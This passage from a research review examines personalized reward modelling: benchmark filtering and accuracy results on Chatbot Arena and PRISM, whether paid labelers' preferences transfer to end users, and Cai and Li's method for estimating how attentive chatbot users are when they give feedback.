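About half of the PRISM participants remain, but only 1% of the Chatbot Arena visitors do, because most visitors had voted too few times for anyone to learn their tastes. The remaining visitors are unusually active, like the busiest workers in TL;DR, and may differ from ordinary users in other ways. In the second step, GPT-4o-mini removed questions with a single correct answer, such as a request to sort numbers. In the third, five language models judged each pair in both orders, and Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

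They then tested several methods on people whose later choices the models had not seen:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that knows nothing about the person (Llama 3.3 70B) | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Same model, shown examples of the person's choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Variational preference learning (8B model) | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Pooled reward model (8B) | 68.3% | 64.3% |
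| Pooled reward model (70B) | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Reward model given a description of the person (70B) | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The margins of error are 4 to 6 percentage points for Chatbot Arena and 1 to 2 for PRISM. The pooled reward models did much better than variational preference learning, which infers a profile from a few choices. This was partly because they were trained on the unfiltered data, which gave them far more examples. Adding a description of the person to the 70B model improved accuracy by less than one point on either dataset, which is within the margins of error.

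Pooled reward models were 4 to 8 points more accurate on Chatbot Arena than on PRISM, depending on their size. These figures don't show how much payment contributed to the gap, or whether unpaid users have clearer preferences than paid participants, because the prompts, the chatbots and the ways of giving feedback also differed. Chatbot Arena visitors chose between two answers, while Ryan and colleagues derived PRISM's pairs from slider ratings, leaving out those that differed by less than 10%. PRISM also deliberately included controversial topics.

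### How filtering lowers the scores

Keeping only contested pairs makes people look less predictable than they are. Suppose a model is right on 85% of 60 clear comparisons and 60% of 40 contested ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If a researcher removes the clear comparisons, the same model's accuracy for the same people drops to 60%. The same effect appears in data from Nie and colleagues' annotators, where the reward model was about 11 points more accurate on unanimous pairs than on a sample that also included disputed ones.

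The filter especially lowers the measured accuracy of language-model judges. The judges disagreed about every remaining pair, so at least one of them contradicted the person's choice each time. Ryan and colleagues then tested Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five judges used for filtering, on these pairs. Its 54% to 57% accuracy without personal information therefore understates how well it would predict people's choices in general.

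Removing easy pairs is reasonable for a benchmark of personalization, since a pair everyone agrees on can't show whether a model can predict an individual's preferences. But people may be less consistent on contested pairs, and without repeated choices, nobody knows how close a score of 64% is to the best achievable. The filter may also have removed some of the best evidence of unusual tastes. When all five judges chose one response and the person chose the other, Ryan and colleagues treated the person's choice as a likely mistake or an attempt to cause trouble, but it could have been the real preference of someone whose tastes consistently differ from what language models predict.

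In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticize the benchmark for selecting suitable questions but including no information about the users. For their own benchmark, which has a nearly identical name, they took questions with lists of what each asker wanted, then had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. The best model picked the answer that followed the list up to 75.9% of the time. But the models normally saw no information about the asker, so this score mostly reflects how well they guess what people tend to want. Nobody in the dataset, paid or unpaid, chose between the answers on their own behalf.

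Newer methods have made modest progress. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer each person's criteria and also draws on the inferred preferences of similar people. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalized benchmarks, and about 3% more when the model combines several sets of criteria.

### What descriptions learned from choices contain

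Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, uses a person's choices to infer what they prefer. A language model generates possible reasons for each choice, keeps those that best help it predict some of the person's other choices, and summarizes them in a short description. It adds a few of the choices as examples. On Chatbot Arena, prediction accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional choice the model could learn from.

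To check the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini compared each one with the PRISM participant's own statement of what they wanted from a chatbot. For descriptions written by Llama 3.3 70B, it found a strong match 56.1% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% when the description was for another participant chosen at random. The difference is small but statistically significant.

This is better evidence of taste than accuracy on held-back labels is, because the participants' statements came from outside the ratings. It isn't conclusive, because the language model's input also included the participants' prompts, so it could have matched people by topic. Somebody who says they want help with creative writing will probably ask for stories, whichever responses they prefer. Repeating the test with descriptions based only on the prompts would show how much the participants' choices between responses add.

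### From paid labels to end users, and back

The most useful test for personalization would be to train a model on paid labels and use it to predict what end users choose, or the reverse. Several of the studies above are close to this test, but their questions were different.

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tested it on crowdworkers' verdicts. Its accuracy was 80.7%, which shows that the two groups' judgments had much in common. The crowdworkers' verdict was "good" for about 69% of all the messages, so a model that always answered "good" would have scored roughly that, though the exact figure depends on which messages had unanimous verdicts. The researchers treated users as a group and didn't try to predict any individual's judgments.

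In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues trained successive chatbots mainly on annotators' preferences and then measured how real users responded. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much they used it. Annotators' pooled judgments therefore seem to reflect what users respond to, at least as measured by engagement. The increase can't be attributed entirely to annotators' preferences, because the team also added image generation and changed the training methods. People may also use a chatbot more without being better served by it.

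Ryan and colleagues carried over something more personal, though only indirectly. They tuned the prompt that tells a language model how to write descriptions on PRISM participants, then used it for Chatbot Arena visitors. They report that it transferred well. When the model received only the descriptions, without examples of the person's choices, the results on Chatbot Arena were mixed:

| Model | No personal information | Description only |
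|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 53.7% |

The two smaller models did better with a prompt that the 70B model had tuned, reaching 54.8% and 59.2%. The margins of error are about 4 points, so most of these differences could be chance. Even a clear gain would show only that the same way of describing people works for both groups, because the descriptions came from each visitor's own choices and no paid participant's preferences helped predict those choices.

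None of these tests compares a person's paid labels with the same person's preferences when using a chatbot, so the group results don't settle whether labelers' individual differences reflect what they prefer as users. Labelers and users could largely agree on what makes a good reply, while labelers differ from one another only in how they read the instructions, as Ruth and Omar do. In that case, a pooled model trained on labelers would serve users well, but personal vectors would not.

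### Estimating which users pay attention

Developers who want to learn from users directly need a way to recognize careless feedback. A lab can give labelers questions with known answers or repeat a comparison, but a chat product can't easily do this because users bring their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a solution for products that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better, as ChatGPT does. The product would generate one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a user who clicks at random will choose it half the time.

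They give each user $j$ an attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1. If a share $p(x)$ of the population would prefer the stronger model's answer to prompt $x$, the probability that user $j$ chooses it is

$$P_j(\text{stronger} \mid x) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta_j \left(p(x) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the stronger model wins 74% of comparisons on average, as in one of Cai and Li's experiments, then over many prompts a fully attentive user would choose it 74% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0 would choose it 50% of the time.

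One person's choices give only a rough estimate of their attentiveness. Over 50 comparisons, the share for the middle user would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, which corresponds to an error of almost 0.3 in attentiveness. Cai and Li therefore estimate all users' attentiveness together with an expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness is distributed among users, then uses that guess and each user's choices to calculate how attentive each user probably is. It revises the distribution to fit these results and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

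The choices alone don't determine a user's attentiveness. Suppose someone chooses the stronger model 60% of the time. They could be fully attentive if the stronger model's answers are better in 60% of cases, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 if its answers are always better, since $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that the stronger model's average win rate is known and the same for all users. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate that rate from a few dozen comparisons.

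In most of Cai and Li's experiments, 400 simulated users made 50 choices each. An existing reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Cai and Li kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a chat model on their choices. On one set of prompts, the trained model beat the original 67% of the time, compared with 63% when it was trained on everyone's choices. Filtering users raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points across the main tests. The gain disappeared when the same model wrote both answers, as expected from the method, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

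The experiments show that the algorithm can find careless users when the simulated users behave as the formula assumes. But the formula, like Agarwal and colleagues' competence number, has no term for taste. It assumes that even a fully attentive user chooses like a random member of the population. Someone who reads every answer and prefers short ones might choose each model half the time if the weaker model tends to write shorter answers. Their estimated attentiveness would then be near zero, and the filter would remove their feedback.

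Cai and Li recognize that the average win rate can differ between users because they ask about different things. They suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account. That would help with differences in topic, but two people who ask the same question can still want different answers. Checking whether a user's choices are consistent wouldn't fully solve this, because users can apply a shortcut as consistently as they follow their tastes.

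They also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. If the product used the same estimate to award these, users could earn more by choosing the answer that most people would prefer. Labelers paid a bonus for agreeing with the majority have the same incentive.
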